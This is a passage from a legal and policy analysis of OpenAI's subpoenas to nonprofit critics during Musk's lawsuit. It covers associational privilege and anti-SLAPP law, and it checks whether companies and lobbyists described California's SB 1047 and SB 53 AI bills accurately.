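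The ruling also raises the question of why OpenAI subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute on 2 October, a month after the judge had put discovery on the bid on hold. OpenAI may have been seeking evidence on Musk's own claim, which it was entitled to do. The central issue in that claim was what Musk expected from his donations. Tegmark and his institute might have known, because they were dealing with Musk on AI safety in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI. That explanation cannot apply to The Midas Project, which did not exist until 2024.

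### The trial

Neither attorney general objected to the restructuring in the end. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers kept their decisions from the jury because nobody from either office would be there to answer questions about them. She also called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and financial incentives were at issue. She refused his request to exclude a set of testimony and exhibits about xAI and the bid, but she would not allow a trial within the trial about xAI's affairs.

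So OpenAI was right that Musk's commercial motives mattered, and it could show them to the jury with evidence about Musk and his company. In that order, the judge decided ten motions from Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft about trial evidence, and none concerned documents from the subpoenaed nonprofits. If the subpoenas had turned up a secret payment from Musk, his lawyers would surely have tried to exclude the evidence. The absence of such a motion fits the nonprofits' claim that there was nothing to find.

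Opening statements in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026). The jury threw out the lawsuit, PBS News reported. OpenAI could defeat Musk's claim about his donations without showing that he had paid anyone to criticise the company, so his loss doesn't show that the subpoenas were justified.

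It is unclear whether OpenAI pursued its counterclaims after the verdict, settled them or dropped them. A verdict against Musk's claims does not establish that his bid was a sham or that he owes OpenAI money. The magistrate judge had postponed OpenAI's requested discovery on the bid, which suggests that the court meant to deal with the counterclaims later. Even if OpenAI won completely on the bid, that would not show whether it had needed Encode's documents on SB 53 to win.

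### Evidence of purpose

OpenAI probably believed that Musk or another rival was behind some of its critics. Such a link could matter to its pending legal claim, and it asked several precise questions about Musk and pursued the theory as far as Gardner's street address. These facts make it hard to believe that the lawsuit was only a pretext.

But OpenAI also wanted to publicly expose its critics' funders, which the lawsuit did not entitle it to do. According to Gizmodo, its representative on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring suggested that competitors were funding them and asked those competitors to "reveal themselves". The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the effort was about exposing conflicts of interest and complained that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their funders. Exposing an opponent's funders is a normal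 aim in politics, but it is not the purpose of discovery. That aim helps explain why OpenAI asked about every donor and about bills that had no clear place in its case against Musk.

Most likely, then, OpenAI was looking for evidence against Musk and also used the same subpoenas to look into its critics' political work. It remains unproven whether anyone at OpenAI also meant the subpoenas to burden them.

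OpenAI's messages with its lawyers would be the most direct evidence of its motives, but they will probably stay confidential. Records of what OpenAI knew before August 2025 about links between Musk and the nonprofits would be almost as useful. A record of a suspicious payment would make the questions about funding look prudent, but if OpenAI had no evidence of such links, Page's phrase "fishing expedition" would be hard to dispute.

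Encode or OpenAI could publish any letters their lawyers exchanged after Encode objected, since letters between opposing lawyers are not confidential in the same way. Kwon's account of routine narrowing would be much more credible if OpenAI offered to drop the SB 53 request, but would lose most of its credibility if OpenAI insisted on the request or, as Calvin says, ignored the objection. LASST could publish the full subpoena it received, which would show whether OpenAI tied its questions about SB 1047 and AB 501 to Musk or wanted everything LASST had on both bills.

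## What courts let a company demand of its critics

OpenAI could subpoena its critics without a judge's permission because, in a federal lawsuit, a party's own lawyer can sign a subpoena for documents held by someone outside the case. A judge normally sees the subpoena only if someone asks for a ruling. The law protects outsiders, especially political groups, but they have to claim that protection themselves and usually have to pay a lawyer to do it.

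### From the subpoena to a ruling

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Relevance is easy to show at this stage, since a document can be relevant without being admissible at trial. To decide proportionality, a judge weighs the likely value of the evidence against the trouble of producing it. The judge must also limit a demand if the party making it could get the same material more easily from someone else.

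*Rule 45* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the lawyer who sends a subpoena to take reasonable steps to spare the recipient "undue burden or expense". The recipient can object in writing within 14 days, or by the deadline for compliance if that comes sooner. The grounds are usually privilege, relevance or cost, according to Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*. Under Rule 45, the sender must then ask the court in the recipient's district for an order compelling production. The recipient can also go to that court first and ask it to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. The judge must quash or narrow a subpoena that demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden.

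A written objection is therefore a strong and fairly cheap defence. Once Encode had objected, OpenAI could get nothing more from it without persuading a judge.

The rules do much less to protect a group from the cost of objecting. A judge who orders someone outside the lawsuit to produce documents must protect them from "significant expense". But according to U.S. Courts material on the rule, that protection technically doesn't apply until the recipient has objected and the sender has asked a judge to compel production. If the sender never asks, nobody reimburses the recipient for the lawyer who read the demand, advised on which messages to preserve and wrote the objection. Even when a judge makes the sender pay, courts disagree about whether the payment should cover lawyers' fees.

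The recipient of a subpoena can ask the judge to penalise a sender who ignored the duty to avoid undue burden, but it has to pay for that motion too, and may lose. It can also object to complying unless the sender agrees to cover its costs, which warns the sender before it goes to court that it may have to pay. This gives the recipient some leverage over a sender who wants the documents, but none over one who is content to leave the subpoena unresolved.

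### The privilege for political groups

A political group can also invoke associational privilege, the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of its members, donors or internal political communications. The privilege goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the NAACP from the state, and a state court fined the civil rights organisation $100,000 for contempt when it refused to hand over its membership lists. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. Members who had been identified in the past had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, so disclosure would deter people from joining even though Alabama had not banned membership.

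In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the privilege to a demand from private litigants. Two same-sex couples were challenging Proposition 8, California's ballot measure banning same-sex marriage, and wanted internal messages from the campaign for the measure as evidence of its motives. The court refused them the messages in which the campaign's core group worked out its strategy. The privilege has protected groups on both sides of American politics.

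In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, by 6 votes to 3, a California rule that made charities give the state attorney general the names of their largest donors. It held that a state needs an important reason for such a demand and must tailor it narrowly. California had collected names from tens of thousands of charities but hardly ever used them to start an investigation.

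The Supreme Court returned to the subject on 29 April 2026 in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (previously *v. Platkin*). New Jersey had subpoenaed an anti-abortion pregnancy centre for its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. The state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether the centre had misled them into thinking it provided abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026). The court unanimously held that the centre could challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains. The subpoena injured the centre as soon as the state issued it, because it would deter donors, according to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues' *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*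 (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union backed the centre, although it supports abortion rights.

This reasoning supports OpenAI's critics, who say that a demand can do harm even if the sender never enforces it. But *First Choice* is a weaker precedent for them than it looks. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) describes it as a decision about standing, the right to bring a claim, and WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears* calls it a procedural victory. The demand in that case also came from New Jersey's attorney general, a government official bound by the First Amendment, whereas OpenAI is a private company.

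Courts have not settled how much that difference matters. The Ninth Circuit applied the privilege between private parties in *Perry*, and there is a good argument for this, since a private demand has legal force only if a court will enforce it. But in *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, noted that *Bonta* was about state action and left the question open. The recipient's location can therefore matter. The San Francisco Foundation could have relied on *Perry* directly. Tyler Johnston might have had to go to a court in Oklahoma, which is in the Tenth Circuit. Since *Grandbouche v. Clancy* (1987), judges there have had to weigh similar questions before ordering this kind of disclosure.

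### One request under the *Perry* test

Under *Perry*, the group first has to make a plausible case that disclosure would discourage people from taking part in its political work. The party that wants the documents must then show three things: that they are highly relevant, that it has tailored the request carefully, and that it can't get the information elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI had asked a judge in California to enforce its demand for all of Encode's documents on SB 53. The test would run as follows:

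1. Would disclosure deter political activity? Sworn statements from staff can be enough to establish this. Nathan Calvin could say that colleagues would stop debating strategy in writing, and that whistleblowers would stop confiding in Encode, if OpenAI could read their messages. Encode would probably pass this step easily for its internal plans, but not for leaflets or mass emails, which it had already shown to the public.
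2. Are the documents highly relevant? Ordinary relevance is not enough. OpenAI's counterclaims were about Musk's bid and his alleged harassment. A message showing that Musk had paid for Encode's work on the bill might qualify, but notes on the wording of a whistleblower clause would not.
3. Did OpenAI tailor the request carefully? It asked for "all" documents on a bill that Encode had spent months campaigning for, so it would almost certainly fail here.
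4. Is the information unavailable elsewhere? Musk was already a party to the case, so OpenAI could have asked him under oath whether he had anything to do with SB 53. It would have to explain why his answers and records were not enough.

The judge would then weigh OpenAI's need for the documents against the harm to Encode, and the request as written would very likely fail. A request for any payment or instruction from Musk about SB 53 would be much more likely to succeed, particularly if OpenAI could give a reason for its suspicion.

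*Perry* does not protect every sensitive document, however. The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to private messages about campaign strategy. Later in the same case, a magistrate judge ordered groups that had campaigned against Proposition 8 to hand over documents shared beyond their core strategists. The Ninth Circuit refused to hear the groups' appeal because no judge had yet held them in contempt. Encode's emails to legislative aides or former OpenAI employees could therefore be harder to protect than its staff memos, even though those recipients would most want secrecy.

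### Chevron's subpoena to Amazon Watch

The closest precedent comes from the same federal district as Musk's lawsuit. The oil company Chevron was fighting an Ecuadorean judgment that ordered it to pay $19 billion for pollution in the rainforest. In New York, it sued the Ecuadorean residents, their lawyers and their advisers, accusing them of bribing judges, ghostwriting expert reports and running a pressure campaign in the United States. It then subpoenaed Amazon Watch, a California nonprofit that was not a party to either case, calling the group a mouthpiece for the defendants. In *We Beat Chevron, but the Fight for Real Justice Continues* (2013), Paul Paz y Miño of Amazon Watch says he received a subpoena on his own doorstep.

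In *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quashed both of Chevron's subpoenas to the group, one for documents and one for testimony. Two of the group's staff had sworn that disclosure would stop colleagues from talking openly and would frighten off supporters and Amazonian communities. One also said that people had followed, filmed and photographed him. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins held that these statements were enough to satisfy the first step of *Perry*.

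Chevron replied that the First Amendment didn't protect Amazon Watch because its campaigns had furthered the fraud. Cousins answered that even a mouthpiece is protected if it only advocates. Lewis Kaplan, the judge in the New York case, had found good reason to suspect five specific acts of fraud, and none of them involved Amazon Watch. Chevron's lawyer conceded at the hearing that no court had held that a pressure campaign puts speech outside the First Amendment and entitles an opponent to discovery.

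Cousins called the requests "egregiously overbroad". Chevron had asked for everything Amazon Watch had on protests and petitions against the company, on six named campaigns and on the management of more than 60 websites and social media pages. Chevron had not shown that it needed to get its evidence from Amazon Watch, and Kaplan had just given it access to the files of a law firm much closer to the alleged fraud.

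The most important similarity between OpenAI's requests and Chevron's is that each company suspected its opponent in court of using a nonprofit, and asked for almost everything the nonprofit had on a campaign. OpenAI had less reason to ask, because Chevron's lawsuit directly alleged a pressure campaign, while OpenAI's counterclaims named none of the nonprofits. But OpenAI asked for much less than Chevron, and confined several of its requests to Musk. Cousins's order does not bind other judges, but a judge who followed his reasoning would probably have rejected the requests about SB 53 and OpenAI's structure, and probably allowed the one about Musk's money.

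The case also shows how much work a group may have to do to win. Amazon Watch won only after ten briefs and a hearing. Cousins did not sanction Chevron, because it had negotiated and taken some steps to meet the group's objections. He let Chevron send new subpoenas within two weeks if they were much narrower, and warned that he would sanction the company if they weren't.

Later rulings in the dispute were less favourable to Chevron's critics. According to Chevron's *Motion for Relief from Order* (2013), Cousins found that the holders of the email accounts had no First Amendment interest in the account records Chevron sought, although he still quashed part of the demand. Kaplan held that some account holders could not object on First Amendment grounds. So even where a company can't read a critic's messages, it may be able to get records about the critic's accounts from an email provider.

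### Lawsuits against critics

California passed a statute in 1992 against SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to burden a critic rather than to win. It lets a defendant ask the judge early in the case to strike a claim. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The company suing must then show that its claim has at least minimal merit, meaning that it is legally sound and that the company has enough evidence to win if a jury believes it. If the company can't, the judge strikes the claim and the company pays the defendant's legal fees.

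This statute would not have helped Encode. It applies to a "cause of action", meaning a legal claim against someone, and OpenAI made no claim against Encode. In *Tendler* (2008), a California appeals court for the same reason rejected anonymous bloggers' attempt to use the statute against a rabbi's request for subpoenas that would identify them. OpenAI's subpoenas also came from a federal lawsuit, where Rule 45 governs them.

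The statute can be very effective against an actual lawsuit. In 2023 Musk's social media company, X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform after he bought it. X blamed the group for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising, and its claims included breach of contract and improper access to data. In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer threw out the case and struck X's claims under the anti-SLAPP law. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as quoted in The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X appealed, and CCDH was still defending its victory two and a half years later, at a hearing on 30 September 2026. The Ninth Circuit judges sounded sceptical of X's arguments, according to Atkins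 (2026), in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

X's suit against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, has gone very differently. After Media Matters reported that major brands' ads were appearing beside neo-Nazi posts on X, Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and in November 2023 X sued the group in federal court in Texas. The Fifth Circuit had ruled in 2019 that Texas's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court. Judge Reed O'Connor let the case go ahead in August 2024, and Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) argued that Musk had in effect already won.

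The two cases differ in that X accuses Media Matters of manipulating images to make the problem look worse than it was. A company that could prove this would have a genuine grievance, but Media Matters has had to pay for years of litigation before any court has decided whether the accusation is true.

X demanded the identity of every Media Matters donor, along with where they lived and how much they had given. O'Connor ordered the group to comply. He accepted that it probably had an associational privilege, but held that it had lost the privilege by failing to search for the documents and list the ones it was withholding. In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit put his order on hold, although it found the group's failure to search "puzzling". It relied on Rule 26 and did not rule on the privilege. It doubted that X needed the name of every donor, "big or small", to prove its case. The donors also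 had reason to be afraid, since Musk had said that X would pursue "anyone funding that organization".

OpenAI asked Calvin for the identity of every Encode funder in language very similar to the request Media Matters faced, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning weighs against OpenAI's request. So does the fact that Encode was not a party to OpenAI's case, whereas Media Matters was the defendant in its own. But this was an emergency ruling that a later panel could overturn, and the judges thought some of Media Matters' communications with donors might be relevant. The case also shows that claiming the privilege can be expensive, because a group may have to find and list its documents before it can refuse to hand them over.

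The Fifth Circuit heard full argument on the donor order in February 2025, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Media Matters* (2024). That July, it told Judge O'Connor to reconsider Media Matters' request to move the case to California. The case was still in Texas in April 2026, when O'Connor ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). He has also ordered X to produce deleted extremist posts that Media Matters wanted for its defence, according to JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters*.

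X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A federal judge in California blocked those suits, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

Even in California, the protection has weakened. On 9 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court can no longer appeal immediately (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*). If the trial judge wrongly denies the motion, the critic may have to go through the whole lawsuit before an appeals court can correct the mistake. Other appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit, still allow immediate appeals, according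 to Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise*.

### Suing the company for its tactics

A critic who sues a company for abusing the courts has to overcome the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, the protection for petitioning that the railroads won in *Noerr*. The doctrine also protects lawsuits unless they are shams, which the Supreme Court defined narrowly in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable person could expect to win it and the company that filed it wants to harm someone through the process of litigation rather than the result.

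Evidence that OpenAI wanted to burden its critics would not be enough to overcome the legal protection for petitioning, because its counterclaims were strong enough to survive Musk's motion to dismiss. The Ninth Circuit's doubt in *Theofel* about whether a subpoena counts as petitioning gives the nonprofits some hope. But a year later, in *Freeman v. Lasky, Haas & Cohler* (2005), the same court extended the protection to alleged misconduct in discovery because the conduct was incidental to a genuine defence. In practice, a nonprofit's best chance of a remedy is with the judge who supervises the subpoena.

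The European Union adopted its own anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024, covering civil cases with a cross-border element. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make an abusive claimant pay the defendant's costs and impose penalties. Every member state except Denmark had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Malta did so first, in 2024. The directive also lets people in the EU claim damages at home if a company from outside the EU brings an abusive lawsuit against them in a foreign court. That could help a European critic if an American developer sued them in the United States, but it is not designed to stop a subpoena to someone who isn't a party to the case.

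### Lawsuits against a statute

A company can also use the courts against AI regulation without suing any of its critics. In December 2025 xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI companies to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law violated its free speech rights and would expose trade secrets, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends transparency laws like this one.

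A company's constitutional challenge to a state law is much easier to justify than a suit against a critic. The state is the defendant and public lawyers argue its case, so the people who campaigned for the law don't have to hire lawyers or hand over their files. If the law is unconstitutional, a court ought to say so, even though the company may be acting purely in its own interest.

A company can still gain from such a suit without winning it. In April 2026 xAI challenged a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to a joint request to suspend the deadlines, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement without deciding whether the law was valid. The lawsuit may not be the only reason for the pause, because the parties noted that legislators might replace or amend the law, according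 to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The governor and attorney general had also already expressed reservations about the law.

### Reforms and the case against them

The most useful reform would be to require a company that subpoenas an advocacy group to cover the group's reasonable legal fees if a judge quashes the demand, or if the company abandons it after the group objects. California already has a narrow version of this rule. After *Tendler*, its legislature gave legal fees to anonymous internet speakers who defeat certain subpoenas from out-of-state lawsuits, provided that the person suing can't show a plausible claim. A similar rule in Rule 45 would give companies a reason to ask for less at the start. It would need an exception for litigants with little money, who may also need evidence from an advocacy group.

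Another reform would require a party to get a judge's permission before asking an advocacy group about its donors or its work on legislation. The party would have to explain its suspicion and show that it had first tried to get the evidence from its opponent in the lawsuit. Judges would then apply most of the *Perry* test before the subpoena arrives, so a charity with one employee would not have to hire a lawyer just to learn that a demand was too broad. But judges would also have to read many requests that the two sides could have settled themselves.

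Judges could also do more under the existing rules. In its brief for Media Matters, the Knight Institute argued that they should apply Rule 26 strictly whenever a demand threatens First Amendment rights. This would help only groups whose disputes reach a judge.

A federal anti-SLAPP law would reduce the difference between California and Texas. Representative Jamie Raskin introduced one in 2022, but Congress did not pass it. To help a group in Encode's position, such a law would have to cover subpoenas as well as claims. The District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP law does this in part by letting some speakers ask a court to quash a demand for their identities.

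The main objection to all these reforms is that they would also protect groups that hold evidence of wrongdoing. Tobacco companies spent decades funding nonprofits that cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease, and those nonprofits' files later helped prove that the industry had deceived the public. Theodore Folkman, the lawyer who wrote Letters Blogatory's *Lago Agrio* (2013), said during the Chevron dispute that he was no great supporter of shielding documents that no established privilege covers. Safety advocates could also regret a stronger privilege. If one of them sued a frontier developer and sought files from Build American AI, that group could use the same rules to resist.

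This is a good argument against making advocacy groups' files off limits, but a weaker one against changing who pays or when a judge gets involved. A company with a well-founded suspicion could still get its evidence after those changes. Chevron did not need Amazon Watch's campaign files to persuade Kaplan, who ruled in 2014 that fraud had produced the Ecuadorean judgment. But Chevron could afford to look for evidence almost anywhere, while a poorer litigant might have only one place to look. If judges had to approve these subpoenas in advance, they should therefore be able to read disputed documents in private and order a group to preserve its files while they decide.

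## Did the companies tell legislators the truth about the bills?

People who defend lobbying as a right or as a source of expertise can still think that a company must not mislead legislators. Some of what the companies and investors told legislators is easy to check. Legislatures publish each version of a bill, so readers can compare a claim about what the bill requires with the version current when the claim was made. The text can't show whether a forecast is right, such as the prediction that a bill will drive companies out of the state.

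### How SB 1047 changed

According to FastDemocracy, the California Assembly amended SB 1047 at least four times in the summer of 2024, on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July and 19 August. Most of the disputed claims came before the August amendments. The table draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which includes the June text, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which describes the later changes. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training. A "covered model" is one large enough to fall under the bill.

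| Provision | Late June and July 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statements | A senior officer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | Ordinary civil liability for lying to the state |
| New models | Covered above 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered if someone gives a covered model at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at any cost | The same, but only above $10 million |
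| Shutdown | Applies to "a covered model" and to derivatives the developer controls | Applies only to models the developer controls |
| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Possible over negligent safety practices before any harm | Possible only when critical harm has happened or is imminent |

### Prison for perjury

Y Combinator, which funds and trains young companies, organised a letter against the bill, and roughly 140 AI start-ups signed the letter. They wrote that the perjury penalty meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

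This was false. A senior officer would have had to swear that the company was complying, and to describe the critical harms its model might reasonably cause. Perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows is untrue, so an officer who merely failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Wiener (2024) made this point on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and called the claim "a scare tactic".

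Andreessen Horowitz had claimed more carefully that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability". Wiener called this misleading too, but the claim about criminal liability was true. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced by Plural Policy, the certification expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury". The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) was also close to the bill's text when it warned of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model’s capabilities", though it should have added that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate.

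Andreessen Horowitz went further in its 2 August reply to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), saying that officers could face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". That is hard to reconcile with the firm's concession in the same letter that perjury requires knowledge of the facts. Its better argument was that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. Companies already do something like this in financial disclosures.

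*California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* raised the related problem that researchers disagreed about which protections against misuse were "appropriate", so a developer could not be sure what it was swearing to. An officer who honestly believed the company complied would have had a good defence, but might still have been nervous about signing. One can therefore reasonably argue that the perjury clause would have worried honest developers, but not that it would have sent them to jail for a failure of foresight.

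### Whether start-ups were covered

Andreessen Horowitz also told Wiener that the bill "applies to startups". The bill covered a newly trained model only if it passed both thresholds in the table, and according to the committee's analysis, the most advanced models of the time were at roughly a tenth of the computing threshold. The firm replied that even early-stage AI start-ups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, and pointed out as evidence that many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train one model, not everything a company had raised. A few very well-funded start-ups might have reached the cost threshold, but the typical start-up would have been far below it.

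But the firm was right about fine-tuning. It said that the bill covered fine-tuned models "regardless of training costs", and the text then in print set a threshold of computing power for them, with no minimum cost. Orrick (2024), a law firm, described the same threshold in July. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning would have brought a company under the bill at about $30 million, and at less as computing power became cheaper. Brookings lists the firm's statement among the misrepresentations, which seems too harsh. Wiener had told the firm that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", which left out the fine-tuning rule, although he mentioned it elsewhere in his letter.

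Andreessen Horowitz falsely claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill put its duties on developers, and someone who modified a model became a developer only by fine-tuning it past the threshold. A start-up that built a product on another company's model would have had nothing to certify.

The firm also misapplied the fine-tuning threshold when it counted three models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. That threshold was for further training of an already covered model. The three were new models, so the relevant threshold was 10^26, and none reached it.

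Start-ups had more reason to worry in the spring. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier version of the bill also covered any model that its developer expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improve, a small company might reach that level cheaply. By 5 June the bill had lost this test and gained the $100 million minimum. In August Wiener added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could change, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. This in effect conceded the firm's narrower point.

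### Whether open-weight models would be barred

Open-weight models, which the industry usually calls open source, can be downloaded. The AI Alliance, a coalition, wrote in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill "seems intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". The coalition's main reason was the shutdown requirement, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Y Combinator similarly warned of a "de facto ban".

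The bill never clearly required developers to be able to shut down copies of a model that other people had downloaded. Before the amendments of 20 June, its definition of a shutdown covered only computers controlled by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. The amendments were meant to simplify this but made it less clear. The new definition listed "a covered model" without any qualification, and then derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the committee evidently meant to exclude those that other people had downloaded, but someone who read only the first item could reasonably think they were included. Brookings found the shutdown objection more ambiguous than the other claims. The objection was arguable in July, but the August amendments added the missing words about control, which made it false by September.

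Critics of the bill had a stronger argument about its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open-weight model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a very large model could help someone build a biological weapon without its safeguards, its developer probably could not have released it openly. The ban would have blocked some future open-weight models, but not all of them.

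The committee's staff had a related concern about the rule that the original developer remained responsible for a model even after someone else had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the minimum computing power for a covered model. They wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, had complained that the bill made developers liable for what others did with their models. He left out that a developer could defend itself by showing it had taken reasonable precautions, but he had found a real weakness in the bill.

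### Wiener's own mistakes

Wiener asked for a debate "rooted in fact", but he also misdescribed his bill. He wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". That was false, because the June text at least allowed the attorney general to go to court over an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings reads that text as also allowing lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The mistake mattered because Wiener was using it to argue that the bill created much less liability than existing law.

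He also said the June amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown rule did not apply to models outside a developer's possession. The amendments had not made this clear, so he had to amend the rule again.

The third dispute was over whether the bill covered companies outside California, and both sides went beyond the text. Y Combinator claimed that these companies would be "free from this burden as written". Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill did not mention doing business in California, and the June definition of a developer doesn't mention it. A court might well have read the bill as Wiener did, but he presented his interpretation as if the bill stated it explicitly.

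Wiener's errors made the bill look milder than it was, while his opponents' errors made it look harsher. Y Combinator's claim was more likely to frighten people, since few start-up founders know perjury law. But Wiener had less excuse for his errors because he had written the bill.

### The August amendments and the companies' letters

Anthropic asked for the largest of the August changes, which limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Brookings thought this "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Anthropic had an interest in the change because it would have been subject to the law. But it had objected to a specific power and proposed an alternative, so legislators could compare the two. After the amendments, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

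In August 2024, OpenAI also sent a letter opposing the bill. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision and had argued for federal action instead, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his press release. If Wiener was right, there was little in the letter to check against the bill. Lovely's *Lies and deception* adds that OpenAI cited the opposition of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members of Congress. Pelosi had relied on those members and on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, and Lovely says that the members and Li had made false claims about the bill. Lovely is a severe critic of the campaign against SB 1047, but a legislator who received all these letters could easily have mistaken one repeated claim for several independent judgments.

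At least one false claim may have changed the bill. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models (R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*). Researchers at Caltech made a similar objection. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". According to Brookings, this misunderstanding probably helped persuade legislators to replace the standard with "reasonable care", which may demand less of developers. There was also a good reason for the change, since courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care.

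### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

In October 2025, Jason Kwon claimed that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53. Anyone can check that claim against the letter Chris Lehane sent to Governor Newsom two months earlier. OpenAI published the letter, titled *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, so it was not lobbying in secret.

Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, never named SB 53. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as "compliant with its state requirements" if it did one of two things:

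- sign a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI; or
- enter into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for risks to national security.

Lehane noted in the same letter that OpenAI had announced it would sign the European code and had committed to working with CAISI. Under his proposal, those commitments would have put OpenAI on course to comply with California's rules before the legislature finished writing them.

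The exemption would have been very broad. A company that qualified could have avoided SB 53's requirements to publish a safety framework, report on new models and report incidents to the state. Read literally, the exemption would also have covered the whistleblower protections, since they too were "state requirements". Lehane did not ask that the federal agreement cover the same subjects as the state law, or that a company lose its exemption if it broke the agreement.

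Lehane's best argument was that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. Filling in a second set of forms does nothing for safety, but California's emergency services do not learn of an incident when a company reports it to European officials. Lehane also argued that federal and European bodies could carry out sensitive tests "that a state simply cannot do". That may well be true, but SB 53 did not require the state to test anything.

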